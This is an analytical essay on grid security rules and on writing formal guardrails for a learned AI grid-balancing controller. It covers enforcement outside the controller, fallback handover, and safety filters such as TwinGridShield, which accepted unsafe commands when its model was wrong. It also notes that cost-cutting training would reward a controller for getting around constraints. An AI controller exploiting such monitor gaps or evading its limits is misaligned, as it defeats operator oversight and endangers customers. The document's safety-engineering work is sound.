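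Operators see breaches as alarms. A status alarm means a device has changed condition, such as a breaker opening, and a limit alarm means a quantity has crossed a threshold. At 1,050 MW, the contingency analysis would flag the possible overload, and the operator would have to start a plan to remove it. The simplest plan is to raise generation by 50 MW in the importing area and lower it by 50 MW in the exporting area.

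If a line trips before anyone acts, the two remaining lines can carry only 800 MW continuously, so the transfer must fall to that level before the emergency rating expires. To be secure against the next loss, which could leave one line carrying everything, the transfer must fall further to 500 MW, half the secure limit before the outage.

### How often operators must check

NERC's *Transmission Operations* (TOP-001-6) requires each transmission operator to ensure that a real-time assessment is done at least once every 30 minutes. IRO-008 requires the same of reliability coordinators. A real-time assessment uses live data to evaluate the grid's present condition and its condition after possible contingencies. It must consider load, generation, outages, equipment ratings, and any known faults in protection systems and remedial action schemes. If it shows a breach of a system operating limit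 (SOL), the transmission operator must start its plan to correct it. A breach of an interconnection reliability operating limit (IROL) must not last longer than Tv, the maximum time allowed for that limit.

ReliabilityFirst's *Documenting Real time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020) describes the assessment as a human judgement on what the tools report, which must still happen if the tools fail, so running the software is not enough to meet this duty. NERC's guide lists several substitutes for failed tools. An operator can rely on its coordinator's tools, or update a saved model to match current conditions and run a study on it. If all live data is lost, the operator can send staff to important substations to read the equipment and report by phone.

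The minimum of one assessment every 30 minutes suits people and conventional power stations better than fast software. AGC receives new measurements every two to six seconds, so a controller working at that pace could issue 300 to 900 rounds of commands between assessments. It could also move the grid from normal to alert and back without any assessment recording the change. Many control centres run their tools far more often than the rule requires, but a safety specification for a learned controller that relies on these more frequent runs would have to require them.

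### Putting the limits into the dispatch

Contingency analysis finds problems in a dispatch that somebody has already chosen. Security-constrained optimal power flow (SCOPF) applies the same tests while choosing it, by looking for the cheapest dispatch that satisfies all limits before and after each listed contingency. Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi (2026), in *When Does Learned Constraint Selection Pay in Security-Constrained Optimisation*, set out the linear version. In words, it minimises the total cost of generation, subject to:

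- total generation = total demand
- minimum output ≤ output ≤ maximum output, for every generator
- |flow on l| ≤ normal rating of l, for every line l
- |flow on l + LODF(l,k) × flow on k| ≤ emergency rating of l, for every line l and every listed outage k

The last constraint sets a limit on the result of the screening formula. Suppose the importing area needs 1,500 MW, local power costs $50 per megawatt-hour and imported power costs $20. Without the last constraint, the cheapest dispatch imports 1,200 MW and costs $39,000 an hour. With it, imports stop at 1,000 MW and the cost rises to $45,000. The N-1 criterion therefore adds $6,000 an hour, even in years when no line trips. Training a controller to cut costs would consistently reward it for finding ways around that constraint.

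This version covers only the loss of lines and similar branches, and only when the loss does not split the network. Losing a generator is also an N-1 event, but modelling it requires assuming which other generators make up the missing power.

The main obstacle is size. Every line needs a test against every outage, which comes to about 23 million constraints on a 2,000-bus network. Very few of them affect the answer. Across 43 test networks, Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi collected every constraint that limited the optimal dispatch in at least one sampled case, and the median number was five. (They set emergency ratings 50% above normal ratings, because with equal ratings most of the cases had no secure dispatch at all.)

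Practical software uses this to solve a smaller problem. It can start with a few constraints, run contingency analysis on the result, add any constraints the result breaches, and solve again. Some researchers train a model to predict which constraints will matter in each case. Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi found almost no benefit from this on fixed networks. Their learned selector saved at most a quarter of a millisecond compared with enforcing every constraint that had mattered in the training data, and it broke limits in 4–5% of cases. The fixed list also missed some constraints on a small, densely connected network whose layout varied.

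The AC version, which includes voltages, is harder still. *Severity-Aware Minimum Security Sets for Accelerated Preventive SCOPF Using Machine Learning* (2026) proposes leaving out the contingencies whose violations barely change the dispatch. This speeds up the calculation, but the paper stresses that a full security check must follow, because the optimisation no longer includes the constraints for every contingency. Van Hentenryck (2025) describes a case in *AI for Power Systems* in which solving SCOPF took more than 2.5 hours, while a trained neural network approximated the answer in under 10 milliseconds. The network's answer is useful as a proposal, but a separate program still has to test it.

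Even an exact SCOPF solution covers only the condition in which the grid settles after a contingency. *Security-Constrained Operation of IBR-Dominated Power Systems* (She, 2026) calls this static security, and uses dynamic security for the path the grid takes to get there. A dispatch can satisfy every SCOPF constraint even if a contingency would make frequency fall far enough to disconnect customers before the grid settles. This is a serious gap for a balancing controller, since most of its effect on a disturbance comes in the first few seconds. Some scheduling models now add limits on how fast frequency may fall, how low it may go and where it must settle. She (2026) counts these among the best-established dynamic constraints because a simple model of the whole grid is enough to calculate them. Voltage recovery and rotor angle stability are harder to express as formulas an optimiser can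 use.

### Preventive and corrective security

Under preventive security, the dispatch must survive each contingency without any new decisions, whereas corrective security allows it to rely on decisions that operators or software make once they know what has failed.

The SCOPF above is preventive, because one dispatch has to satisfy the limits both before and after every outage. A corrective SCOPF gives each outage k its own later dispatch and applies the post-contingency limits to that one instead. It adds a constraint to link the two:

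|output after k − output before k| ≤ what the generator can change in the time allowed

*Self-Supervised Learning of Parametric Approximation for Security-Constrained DC-OPF* (2026) uses this form, adding a variable for the demand disconnected in each outage so that the problem still has a solution when generators cannot change their output fast enough. The penalty on that variable determines when the optimiser cuts off customers. NERC's table covers the same decision with "yes" and "no" entries.

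To see how much corrective security saves, suppose the three lines can also carry 550 MW for five minutes, and that batteries can cut the transfer by 100 MW within one minute by discharging on one side and charging on the other. The grid could then import 1,100 MW. If a line tripped, each remaining line would carry 550 MW for up to a minute, then 500 MW once the batteries responded. The hourly cost would fall from $45,000 to $42,000.

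The saving depends entirely on the batteries. If they fail to respond, both surviving lines are still at 550 MW when the five minutes run out, and the operator cannot continue securely without disconnecting someone. Under the preventive dispatch, a battery failure would not have affected those lines. An operator who adopts corrective security therefore needs evidence about the controller as well as the network, and the N-1 list does not require any about the controller.

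A remedial action scheme acts after a failure, and NERC describes its actions as corrective. But engineers fix its logic beforehand, so She classes the logic and settings as preventive decisions and keeps "corrective" for choices that use information from after the event. By the same reasoning, the control law of a frozen learned controller would be part of the grid's configuration, and the security study should simulate it along with the lines and generators. This reasoning is harder to apply to an adaptive controller, because its control law may have changed since the study.

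### From market limits to load shedding

In areas with electricity markets, the economic dispatch software is usually the first to enforce the limits, because its constraints include the latest line and contingency limits. Most market software lets the optimiser breach a limit at a very high penalty price, because otherwise it would produce no dispatch when no solution satisfies every constraint. Anyone copying these limits into a specification would need to state whether the penalty prices are copied too.

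Operators step in when the dispatch leaves a breach uncorrected or when conditions change too quickly for the dispatch to respond. Under TOP-001-6, generator operators and distribution companies must obey an operating instruction unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements, and they must report when they can't comply. If organisations have calculated different operating limits for the same equipment, the transmission operator must work to the stricter one.

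A protection relay measures current and voltage at its own location and automatically opens a breaker when they indicate a fault or a dangerous overload, often within a fraction of a second. This protects the equipment but can make things worse for the rest of the grid. If the three lines are carrying 1,200 MW and one trips, the other two carry 600 MW each. If a relay then disconnects one of these to prevent damage, the last line must carry all 1,200 MW, more than twice its emergency rating, and will soon trip as well. Cascading failures spread in this way even though each relay works as designed.

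Automatic load shedding is the last defence. Under-frequency relays disconnect blocks of customers in stages as frequency falls, but they don't respond to an overloaded line while frequency is normal. In a very large grid, frequency usually stays close to normal even when a line is overloaded. In 2003, losing 1,000 MW moved the frequency of North America's eastern grid by only about 0.03 Hz. When the relays don't act, operators have to notice the problem and shed load by hand, in the right place and in time.

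### August 2003

*DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault* (Shepard, 2003) reported that the blackout of 14 August 2003 left 50 million people without power. The task force's account mostly describes checks that nobody ran and tools that failed without anyone noticing, including the operators in northern Ohio.

FirstEnergy, which operated the local transmission network, and MISO, the reliability coordinator for a wide area of the Midwest, should both have seen the trouble coming. At about 12:15 MISO's state estimator produced a solution with too much error because its model showed a line in service that was out. An analyst switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, corrected the model and got good results by 13:07, but forgot to switch the trigger back on before going to lunch.

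His colleagues noticed at about 14:40. By then another line had tripped, and its status did not reach the model automatically either, so the estimator failed again. At 15:09 a MISO operator wrongly said that this line was in service. A phone call to PJM about 20 minutes later corrected the error. MISO's estimator and contingency analysis were back in full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade began.

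In FirstEnergy's control room, the alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14 while processing an event, and new data piled up behind it. When the server running the software failed at 14:41, its functions moved automatically to a backup server, as designed, but the stalled program moved with them, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. The operators' screens, which normally refreshed every one to three seconds, at times took up to 59 seconds to refresh. Automatic pages alerted the company's IT staff, who restarted the main server at 15:08. They believed they had fixed the problem, but the alarms were still frozen, and they had not told the operators that anything was wrong.

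The operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was happening. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) found that more than 90 minutes passed before they began to suspect the alarm system. Other control rooms phoned to report trouble on FirstEnergy's lines, but the operators discounted the reports because their own out-of-date displays showed no trouble.

Meanwhile the grid was moving out of its secure state. A 597 MW generating unit near Cleveland had tripped at 13:31, and FirstEnergy did not run a contingency analysis afterwards. Investigators later modeled the eastern grid with more than 43,000 buses and tested over 800 contingencies against conditions at 15:05. The grid would have survived all of them. Then a 345 kV line sagged into an overgrown tree and tripped. After that, two of the tested contingencies would have pushed other lines beyond their emergency ratings, but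 nobody in the control room knew the line was out.

More lines then tripped. By about 15:46, only disconnecting at least 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout, and it may already have been too late. Nobody tried this, and at 16:06 the loss of another overloaded line set off the cascade. Frequency had stayed well within normal bounds all afternoon, so a controller that monitored only frequency would have detected nothing to correct.

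FirstEnergy's minimum acceptable voltage, 90% of nominal, was also too low. The task force calculated that if the Perry nuclear plant had tripped after that first 345 kV line, voltage at one substation would have been on the point of collapse at 92.5%. Even a timely contingency analysis with good data could therefore have rated a condition acceptable when the area was about to lose its supply.

### Why checking became mandatory

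The rules in 2003 required operators to return an insecure grid to a secure state within 30 minutes. But FirstEnergy did not routinely run contingency studies during the day, and many other control areas had no tool that ran them in real time. The rules also had no legal force. The Southeast Missourian's *Ohio utility to blame for massive blackout* reported that investigators found four violations of industry standards by FirstEnergy, and that the industry largely regulated itself, with no penalties.

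Congress added section 215 to the Federal Power Act through the Energy Policy Act of 2005. That section makes NERC's standards binding once FERC approves them, and the first became enforceable in 2007. The 2005 act also allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, a ceiling that has since risen with inflation.

Regional organisations do most of the enforcement. One of them, MRO, lists monitoring and enforcing compliance among its main responsibilities in its *2026 Regional Summer Assessment*. The penalty for a violation depends partly on the violation's severity level and on the risk factor assigned to the requirement. The requirement to make an assessment every 30 minutes has a "high" risk factor.

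Rules for the tools themselves came later. NERC's petition for two standards on monitoring and analysis listed the 2003 blackout report among the documents that informed them. FERC's *Order Approving Reliability Standards* (2016) accepted both and directed NERC to raise the risk factor of several requirements to "high". NERC's *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities* (TOP-010) requires operators to have criteria for the quality of live data, show that quality on their displays and address bad data at its source. It also requires a separate monitor, which FirstEnergy did not have in 2003, to warn operators when the alarm processor fails.

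TOP-001-6 covers some of the other weaknesses. Operators have the authority to approve planned outages of their monitoring tools, so IT staff can't take a system down without their agreement. Operators must report unplanned outages of 30 minutes or more to the coordinator and affected neighbours. Control centres must test their backup data links at least every 90 days.

Despite these duties, tool failures are still too common to ignore. Calhoun and Thiry (2021), in *Real-time Assessments*, describe a joint review in which staff from FERC, NERC and the regional organisations visited nine control rooms. They raise questions that were already relevant in 2003, such as how an operator recognises stale data or tells a data problem from a model problem, and how a utility that relies on its coordinator as a backup knows that the coordinator is testing all of its contingencies. In June 2026, NERC's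 *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) announced new advice from recent incidents, including one in which a SCADA system switched to its backup.

Operators can show that they followed the 30-minute rule with dated computer logs or checklists that record when each assessment took place. Under NERC's guide, they need not prove that every data point was arriving correctly. An auditor can therefore confirm that an assessment happened at 15:00 without knowing whether its model had the right lines in service or whether its voltage limits were above the point of collapse.

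## Can an AI controller's guardrails be written in the same form?

Engineers could write most of a balancing controller's guardrails as security rules. These guardrails would still depend on an accurate model of the grid, as contingency analysis does today. They would also need some quantities that the existing rules lack, because those rules deal mainly with equipment that trips, whereas a faulty controller can stay connected and do the opposite of what the grid needs.

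A security rule has a starting condition, an event, a permitted response, limits and a time allowed. The controller's commands belong under the permitted response. In plain words, a specification for it would require that from every permitted state, after every listed contingency, and whatever commands the controller may issue, the limits hold within the stated times. Formally:

for all x in X, c in C and u in U(x): path(x, c, u) ⊨ φ

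X is the set of permitted starting states. C is the contingency list, plus the case in which nothing fails. U(x) is the set of command sequences the controller may issue from state x. The path is the course of events that follows under the world model, the mathematical model of the grid. The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies", and φ stands for the limits with their times.

The formula covers every command the controller may issue, including those it would never choose. Engineers can therefore check it without knowing anything about the neural network inside, and retraining the network doesn't invalidate the result. However, something outside the network has to keep its commands within U(x), for example by using control barrier functions. A set that is safe in the worst case will also exclude some commands that would have done no harm.

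### Limits that depend on time

Security rules are full of phrases like "within 15 minutes", and signal temporal logic is a standard notation for them. Its statements are about signals, meaning quantities that vary over time. Two operators are enough here:

- always[a, b] p means that p holds at every moment between a and b from now.
- eventually[a, b] p means that p holds at one or more moments in that period.

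Without a time range, "always" covers the whole time the controller is in service. An arrow (→) means "if the first part is true, the second must be too".

Some existing rules need only one line. NERC does not let a balancing area exceed its ACE limit for more than 30 minutes in a row. With one-minute averages, that is:

always(eventually[0, 30 min](ACE is within its limit))

At every minute, the area must either be within its limit or return to it within the next 30 minutes. NERC's yearly score, CPS1, does not fit this pattern because it is an average.

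The logic also gives each statement a margin. "Imports are at most 1,000 MW" holds with 40 MW to spare at 960 MW and fails by 30 MW at 1,030 MW. The margin of an "always" statement is the smallest margin in the period. Testers can use these margins to search for the scenario that comes closest to a breach, which is more efficient than simulating random scenarios until one fails.

### The network and the reserve

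The following specification is an illustration with invented numbers. A learned controller runs a fleet of batteries on a 50 Hz grid whose spinning machines store 100,000 megawatt-seconds of kinetic energy. The fleet can charge or discharge at up to 750 MW and can store 1,500 megawatt-hours (MWh). Half of the fleet is in an area that imports power over the three identical lines from the earlier example. Each line can carry 400 MW continuously and 500 MW for 15 minutes. The operator secures the grid against a sudden loss of 1,000 MW and wants frequency to stay at or above 49.2 Hz.

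With all three lines in service, imports must not exceed 1,000 MW. If one line trips, each of the others must stay within 500 MW and be down to 400 MW after 15 minutes. Within 30 minutes, imports must be down to 500 MW so that the area can withstand another loss. Formally:

always(three lines in service → imports ≤ 1,000)

always(a line trips → always[0, 15 min](flow on each other line ≤ 500) and always[15 min, 30 min](flow on each other line ≤ 400))

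always(two lines in service for over 30 min → imports ≤ 500)

Existing rules and ratings supply almost everything in this clause, but the 1,000 MW figure comes from the world model and is correct only for one network layout.

The reserve clause takes more work. In plain words, frequency must stay at or above 49.2 Hz after any listed loss, without disconnecting customers:

always(contingency c occurs → always[0, 60 s](frequency ≥ 49.2))

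This is the outcome that the operator cares about, but a controller can't wait for the loss to find out whether it complies. It needs a condition on the present:

always(for every c in C, R(c) ≥ L(c))

L(c) is the power lost in contingency c, and R(c) is the power that equipment still working after c can add in time. How soon that must be depends on the physics. If the reserve rises steadily from zero until it covers the loss after T seconds, the average shortfall over that period is half the loss, so:

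drop in frequency = f₀ × L × T / (4 × kinetic energy)

For a loss of 1,000 MW and a drop of 0.8 Hz, T is 6.4 seconds, ignoring the small benefit from motors slowing down. A controller could hold 1,000 MW of reserve and still fail the clause if the reserve took ten seconds to arrive.

R(c) is a new quantity because it depends on the contingency. If the batteries provide 300 MW of a 1,000 MW reserve and the contingency is the failure of their controller, only 700 MW is left.

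### What the batteries can do

A battery can run out of energy within an hour, which rarely happens to a power station with fuel on site. A controller might obey every limit from second to second and still drain the battery fleet over an afternoon, until the batteries can no longer supply the reserve they are counted as providing.

Suppose the fleet must be able to sustain its 300 MW of reserve for half an hour and loses 10% of the energy as it discharges. It then has to hold 300 × 0.5 / 0.9, or about 167 MWh. It also needs room to absorb 300 MW for half an hour in case a large load drops off, as the Virginia data centres did. With a 10% loss on charging, that takes 135 MWh of empty space. The clause is:

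always(no reserve in use → 167 ≤ stored energy ≤ 1,365)

The condition "no reserve in use" is easy to forget. Without it, the controller would have to stop discharging during an emergency to preserve the energy reserved for emergencies.

Ramp limits, which cap how fast output may change, can conflict with the reserve clause. A cap of 20 MW per second sounds prudent, but only 128 MW would arrive in 6.4 seconds, less than half of the fleet's share. The limit has to depend on direction. Output may change by at most 20 MW per second when the change would worsen the frequency error, and by up to 100 MW per second when it would reduce it:

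always(change worsens the frequency error → ramp ≤ 20)

always(change reduces the frequency error → ramp ≤ 100)

Each clause looks reasonable by itself, so somebody has to check that a controller can satisfy all of them together. If none can, the specification will end up with informal exceptions.

### The controller's own fault as a contingency

Engineers need a size in megawatts to list the battery controller's failure alongside the stuck breakers and failed protection in NERC's planning table. If a failure can swing the fleet from discharging at 750 MW to charging at 750 MW, the grid loses 750 MW of supply and gains 750 MW of demand, so the size is 1,500 MW. This full range is the right size even if the fleet usually operates near zero, because a faulty controller could drive it to one extreme and then the other.

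The formula for the initial rate of change then gives a fall in frequency of 50 × 1,500 / (2 × 100,000), or 0.375 Hz per second, compared with 0.25 Hz per second after a loss of 1,000 MW. Even if 1,000 MW of reserve arrived over 6.4 seconds as planned, frequency would fall below 49.2 Hz after about 2.4 seconds, and 300 MW of that reserve was supposed to come from the fleet that has just failed.

The operator could hold more reserve, but other equipment would have to supply all 1,500 MW within only about 4.3 seconds, according to the formula. The reserve would therefore have to be 50% larger and arrive faster. Even then, the lines could overload with none out of service. Half of the fleet is in the importing area, and its share of the swing could raise imports by up to 750 MW. If imports were already at the 1,000 MW limit, each line would carry 583 MW, well above its emergency rating.

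Capping the swing at the secured loss is better in this example. If the fleet may charge or discharge at no more than 500 MW, its worst fault is a 1,000 MW swing. Imports would rise by at most 500 MW, which puts each line at exactly 500 MW. The cap gives up a third of the fleet's power, and the operator can compare the value of that power with the price of the extra reserve. Splitting the fleet between two controllers would reduce each fault to 750 MW without a cap, provided the controllers never fail together.

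The cap and the ramp limit both have to be built into the inverters or another device that the learned controller cannot change. If they exist only in the controller's software, the fault that causes the swing may also remove them. With the 20 MW per second limit built into the inverters, the full 1,500 MW swing would take 75 seconds, and a monitor that stopped it after ten seconds would hold the loss to 200 MW.

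The clause itself is short:

always(|output| ≤ 500), enforced outside the controller

"controller fault" is in C, with L = 1,000 and R excluding the fleet

The size in this clause describes only a sudden swing. The clause wouldn't cover a controller that pushed output up and down in time with one of the grid's natural oscillations, which could do harm with far fewer megawatts.

### Authority, bad data and handover

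The operating states offer a ready-made scale for how much freedom the controller should have. In the normal state it may use the full 500 MW in either direction. When the grid enters the alert state, output must stay within 300 MW of its level at that moment, which is enough to deliver the reserve. In an emergency the fallback controller, a simpler one that engineers trust, takes over:

always(state is alert → |output − output when the alert began| ≤ 300)

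always(state is emergency → fallback in control)

*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar sequence for autonomous systems in general. A hard breach narrows the permitted actions, a persistent breach returns the system to a conservative policy, and a sustained high-risk state requires human approval before the system commits to any action.

Restricting the controller's authority should not require the fleet to cut its output. If the fleet were discharging 500 MW when frequency fell, a rule that cut it to zero would add a 500 MW loss to the original disturbance. The alert clause therefore measures from the fleet's present output rather than from zero.

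The clause also needs an up-to-date operating state, which depends on contingency analysis that operators may run only every 30 minutes. A specification could treat any result more than five minutes old as an alert:

always(age of last assessment > 5 min → state is alert)

Missing data is fairly simple to handle. AGC receives measurements every two to six seconds, so a gap of 12 seconds means that at least one is missing. At that point the controller holds its output steady, and after 30 seconds it hands over:

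always(age of data > 12 s → output constant)

always(age of data > 30 s → fallback in control)

The age of the data has to come from the meter's own time stamp. If the control centre stamps data on arrival, a stalled server can send out old values that look new. The fallback should rely only on the frequency at each battery's terminals, as a governor does, or it will fail for the same reason as the controller it replaces.

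Data that is wrong but plausible is much harder to handle. A state estimator can reject one odd reading because others contradict it, but it can't do this when a set of readings is consistently wrong. Every limit in the specification applies to the real grid, but the controller has only an estimate of the grid's state. Engineers can allow for this by assuming a maximum error, say 20 MW on imports, and lowering a 1,000 MW limit to 980 MW. The guarantee then holds only if the error stays within 20 MW, an assumption that may be least reliable when equipment is failing.

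Handover must take at most one second, start from the present output and last until an operator approves a return:

always(handover trigger → eventually[0, 1 s](fallback in control))

always(fallback in control and no operator approval → fallback stays in control)

One second at 0.375 Hz per second uses up nearly half of the 0.8 Hz allowance, so handover cannot replace the cap on the swing.

A quick handover is also useless if the fallback inherits a hopeless position. Suppose the batteries in the importing area are discharging 100 MW, imports are at the 1,000 MW limit, and the fallback's first act is to set the batteries to zero. Imports rise to 1,100 MW, and the grid is no longer secure. The specification needs one more clause, requiring the learned controller to stay among the states from which the fallback can meet every limit:

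always(state is in F)

F is the set of those states. Finding it requires studying the fallback controller, the network and the batteries together, and repeating the study when any of them changes.

| Clause | How well it translates | What the existing rules lack |
|---|---|---|
| N-1 transfer limit | Directly | A bound on measurement error |
| Battery energy and ramp | Directly, from equipment ratings | A ramp limit that depends on direction |
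| Missing data | Directly | An age limit for each measurement |
| Reserve for the largest loss | With a new quantity | The reserve left after each contingency |
| Controller fault | With a new quantity | The largest swing that hardware allows |
| Shrinking authority | With a new quantity | A live operating state |
| Handover | With a new quantity | The set of states from which the fallback can recover |
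| Wrong but plausible data | Poorly | Any reliable test for it |

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, set up a £59 million programme to build guardrails of this general kind. The programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), lists balancing electricity grids first among areas for an early demonstration.

Under the plan, experts build and audit a world model with help from AI. They then write a specification about what happens in the modelled world, because a rule about the controller's inputs and outputs alone can't express physical safety. An AI system searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification and delivers it as a certificate. A program simple enough for people to verify by hand checks the certificate, so nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof. Dalrymple also wanted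 a backup policy in case verification fails, and a check during operation that incoming data still fits the world model.

The typical property in the thesis has the form "if A is true of the system at one time, the probability that B is true at a later time lies within a stated range." A security rule fits this form well, with A as the starting condition plus the contingency and B as the set of limits at the deadline. But an N-1 rule includes no probability, because it requires B after every listed event, however unlikely. For a grid, this kind of rule is easier to start with, given how little data exists on the worst events. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* argues that "probably safe" isn't good enough for energy grids and calls for mathematical guarantees, but a guarantee in Dalrymple's sense may itself be a proved upper limit on the chance of harm.

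Another of Dalrymple's examples fits a balancing controller badly. It limits the probability that an AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing, which is a sensible baseline for many systems. But if a power station trips and the batteries fail to respond, customers lose supply just as they would have if the controller had done nothing, so the failure wouldn't count toward the limit. A balancing controller has a duty to act, so its specification needs limits that don't depend on that comparison.

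ARIA's call for application projects, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), lists real-time power dispatch that balances supply and demand and responds to disturbances. ARIA sought areas with settled science, problems in a range of sizes, and an existing method to use as a baseline. Grids fit all three criteria well. ARIA offered £5.4 million to about ten teams for pilot studies and planned roughly £8 million more for two to four of them. The stretch goal was for an operator to be using such a system in practice by 2028.

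The energy pilots included SAINTES and SAGEflex. SAGEflex, at the University of Oxford, aimed to coordinate very large numbers of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries. Each device or group would have its own learned controller, trained to work well alongside the others. According to the university's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, the team would develop "rigorous safety specifications", a graded set of test problems and a software platform. Thomas Morstyn, who led the project, said the lack of rigorous safeguards was the fundamental gap holding back industry adoption. The university's *SAGEflex* page lists the project's dates as February 2025 to May 2026 and its last objective as making the platform work with ARIA's approach.

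The *ARIA SAGEflex* page from Morstyn's laboratory, PSAL Oxford, lists two key outputs, both of which are ways to train or use a controller. One uses reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to adjust the power that AI data centres draw to help steady grid frequency. The other, *GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026), trains a separate neural network for each device to act on local measurements without communicating. During training, a detailed model of the local electricity network lets each controller learn how its actions affect voltages and power flows.

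Unlike the specification above, GradMAP uses the network's physical limits to shape what the controllers learn before deployment. Controllers trained this way may almost always respect the limits, but the training gives a third party no way to check that they do so for every permitted state and contingency. To provide that assurance, someone would still have to write the clauses and either prove that the trained controllers meet them or enforce them from outside.

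### Why the programme changed course

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning part of the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so many of the abilities the money was meant to develop would probably arrive without it. ARIA then dropped the second round of funding for physical applications such as grids, but let the pilots finish. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now describes eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million.

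In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds a political reason. The original plan was made in the hope of an international agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified gatekeepers, and such an agreement had become less likely. Ammann still lists energy-grid balancing as a possible use.

None of these reasons involves a failure on the grid. The programme stopped before anyone had tried the full combination of world model, specification and proof on a balancing controller in service, so its change of course is weak evidence either way about whether the approach would work there.

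Ammann cautions that the hardest step, a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable, "may not be tractable", and the thesis proposes learned certificates instead. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity rather like energy that always decreases as the system moves toward its resting point. Finding such a function for a complicated system is hard but checking one is much easier, so an AI can search for it and a small trusted program can check the result. The thesis also describes certifying a main controller, a monitor and a backup together, which resembles the handover clause. If AI makes proofs easy to produce, most of the remaining risk will be in the specification and the assumptions behind it, and Ammann wants people to concentrate their checking there.

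### Are grids a natural fit?

Dai and colleagues make the strongest claim for grids in a paper first posted in December 2025. Their general argument starts from what they call the autonomy paradox, that a system needs more formal structure as it gains more freedom to act. Generative AI produces outputs that resemble its training data, and these can be highly plausible but still break a physical constraint. Dai and colleagues therefore argue that designers should build the constraints in, test the system against the worst plausible conditions, and decide beforehand when it must give up control.

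Dai and colleagues think worst-case reasoning is already built into the institutions that run power grids, because operators have to meet explicit limits and prepare for credible contingencies. They recommend passing an AI's proposals through the same security constraints, with conservative redispatch, automatic protection and finally controlled load shedding as fallbacks.

This part of the argument is convincing, and the worked specification supports it, because the N-1 clause needed hardly anything new. However, the paper is conceptual and tests none of this on a grid. Its case for using "flow-based" generative models is weaker. It rests partly on the claim that power systems are "organized around flows and dynamics", but these models transform one probability distribution into another, which has little to do with moving power along a line. The reason to use them would be that they can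 generate realistic combinations of weather and outages for testing.

The existing limits are also only partly explicit. They are precise for equipment ratings and steady flows, but much less so for acceptable voltages, stability and the first few seconds after a fault.

A specification that begins "from every permitted state" also leaves a gap, because it requires nothing of the controller once the grid has left those states. After a second, unlisted failure, the controller could do anything and still meet the specification. The authority clause fills some of this gap by handing emergencies to the fallback, but the fallback then needs rules that specify which limit to give up first when no action satisfies them all.

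### When the model is wrong

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) places a check between a language-model assistant and a grid's controls. The check calculates each command's effect on a model of the network and blocks any command that would split the network, overload a line, exceed a generator's limits or cut too much load. Rafy proves that no released command can break these rules, provided the model is exact and every command goes through the check. In Rafy's experiment, this guarantee weakened quickly when the grid differed from its model.

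The main test used a standard 14-bus network, with a random generator standing in for a compromised assistant. The generator proposed 421 unsafe commands in 500 trials, and the check blocked them all. Rafy points out that this was inevitable because the test used the same model to label commands as unsafe and to block them. The result confirms only that the program implements its own rules correctly.

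The other test made the grid differ from its model. When the true load at each bus differed from its measured value by up to 20%, the check accepted 5.63% of the unsafe commands. When the true line ratings were 20% lower than the modelled ones, it accepted 30.09%. These figures come from a small network with invented ratings and a simplified power-flow model, so they don't predict error rates on a real grid. The difference between them is still informative, because random load errors partly cancel out, while ratings that are all too high make every line look safer than it is.

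In the three-line example, if the real ratings were 20% below the modelled ones, each line's emergency rating would be 400 MW instead of 500 MW, and the true N-1 limit would be 800 MW instead of 1,000 MW. A controller that followed its specification exactly could still import 1,000 MW, and the loss of one line would then overload each of the other two by 100 MW.

An operator could plan for this by limiting imports to 800 MW. At the earlier prices, this would raise the hourly cost from $45,000 to $51,000, and the $6,000 increase is as much as the N-1 criterion itself costs. Nobody would want to pay that permanently without evidence that the ratings were so uncertain.

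Dalrymple's check that live data still fits the model would catch some errors. If the controller orders a change of 50 MW and the flows change by only 20 MW, something is wrong with the model or the batteries, and the fallback should take over. But flow measurements don't show whether a line's rating is too high. In 2003 an overgrown tree had in effect lowered the rating of a 345 kV line, and no meter in the control room could have shown it. Only inspections or sensors on the lines can confirm the ratings in the world model.

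Model error affects conventional dispatch as well as learned controllers, since both depend on the same ratings and would make the same mistake. But the error matters more often when a cost-cutting controller constantly operates at the limit, and people may relax their own safety margins if they believe a proof has made them unnecessary.

### Judgement that nobody wrote down

Written rules can work on today's grids partly because experienced people apply them. An operator may postpone maintenance when a storm is coming, or distrust a meter that has been wrong before. The European rules depend on this judgment, since operators add some multiple failures to their contingency list when conditions make those failures more likely. If engineers copied only the written limits into a specification, they would unintentionally remove the protection this judgment adds.

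The programme's research goals, as Ammann lists them, include helping people express requirements when their knowledge is tacit, incomplete or spread across several organisations. Interviews and reviews of past incidents would recover some of this knowledge. Engineers could also check old operating logs for times when operators were stricter than a proposed specification would require. Each case would be either unnecessary caution or a sign that the specification is missing a clause, and the operators could often say which.

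A specification can also leave room for judgement without trying to describe it. One clause could let an operator tighten any limit at any time, for any reason:

always(imports ≤ the smaller of the written limit and the operator's limit)

This works because a tighter limit on imports usually costs money and leaves the network more secure, though not always, since cutting imports uses up local generation that the area may need as reserve. Relaxing a limit is different. In an emergency an operator may knowingly overload a line for ten minutes to avoid disconnecting a hospital, but a clause that permitted any such exception would make the other clauses worthless. When a grid faces ten contingencies at once, as PJM's did in the 2022 storm, there may be no action that satisfies every limit. Engineers can rank the limits in advance for the combinations they have thought of. For other combinations,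 the controller should hold its output steady where that is safe and leave the choice to a person, who may have only a few minutes to make it.

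## How can the guardrails be enforced while the controller runs?

The worked specification holds only if the battery controller's commands stay within a permitted set. Engineers can encourage this in training by penalising every breach of a limit. They can also enforce it in operation with a safety filter, which changes or blocks commands outside the set before they reach the grid. Only the filter can guarantee that the limits hold, and only if its model of the grid is accurate enough.

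### Penalties in training

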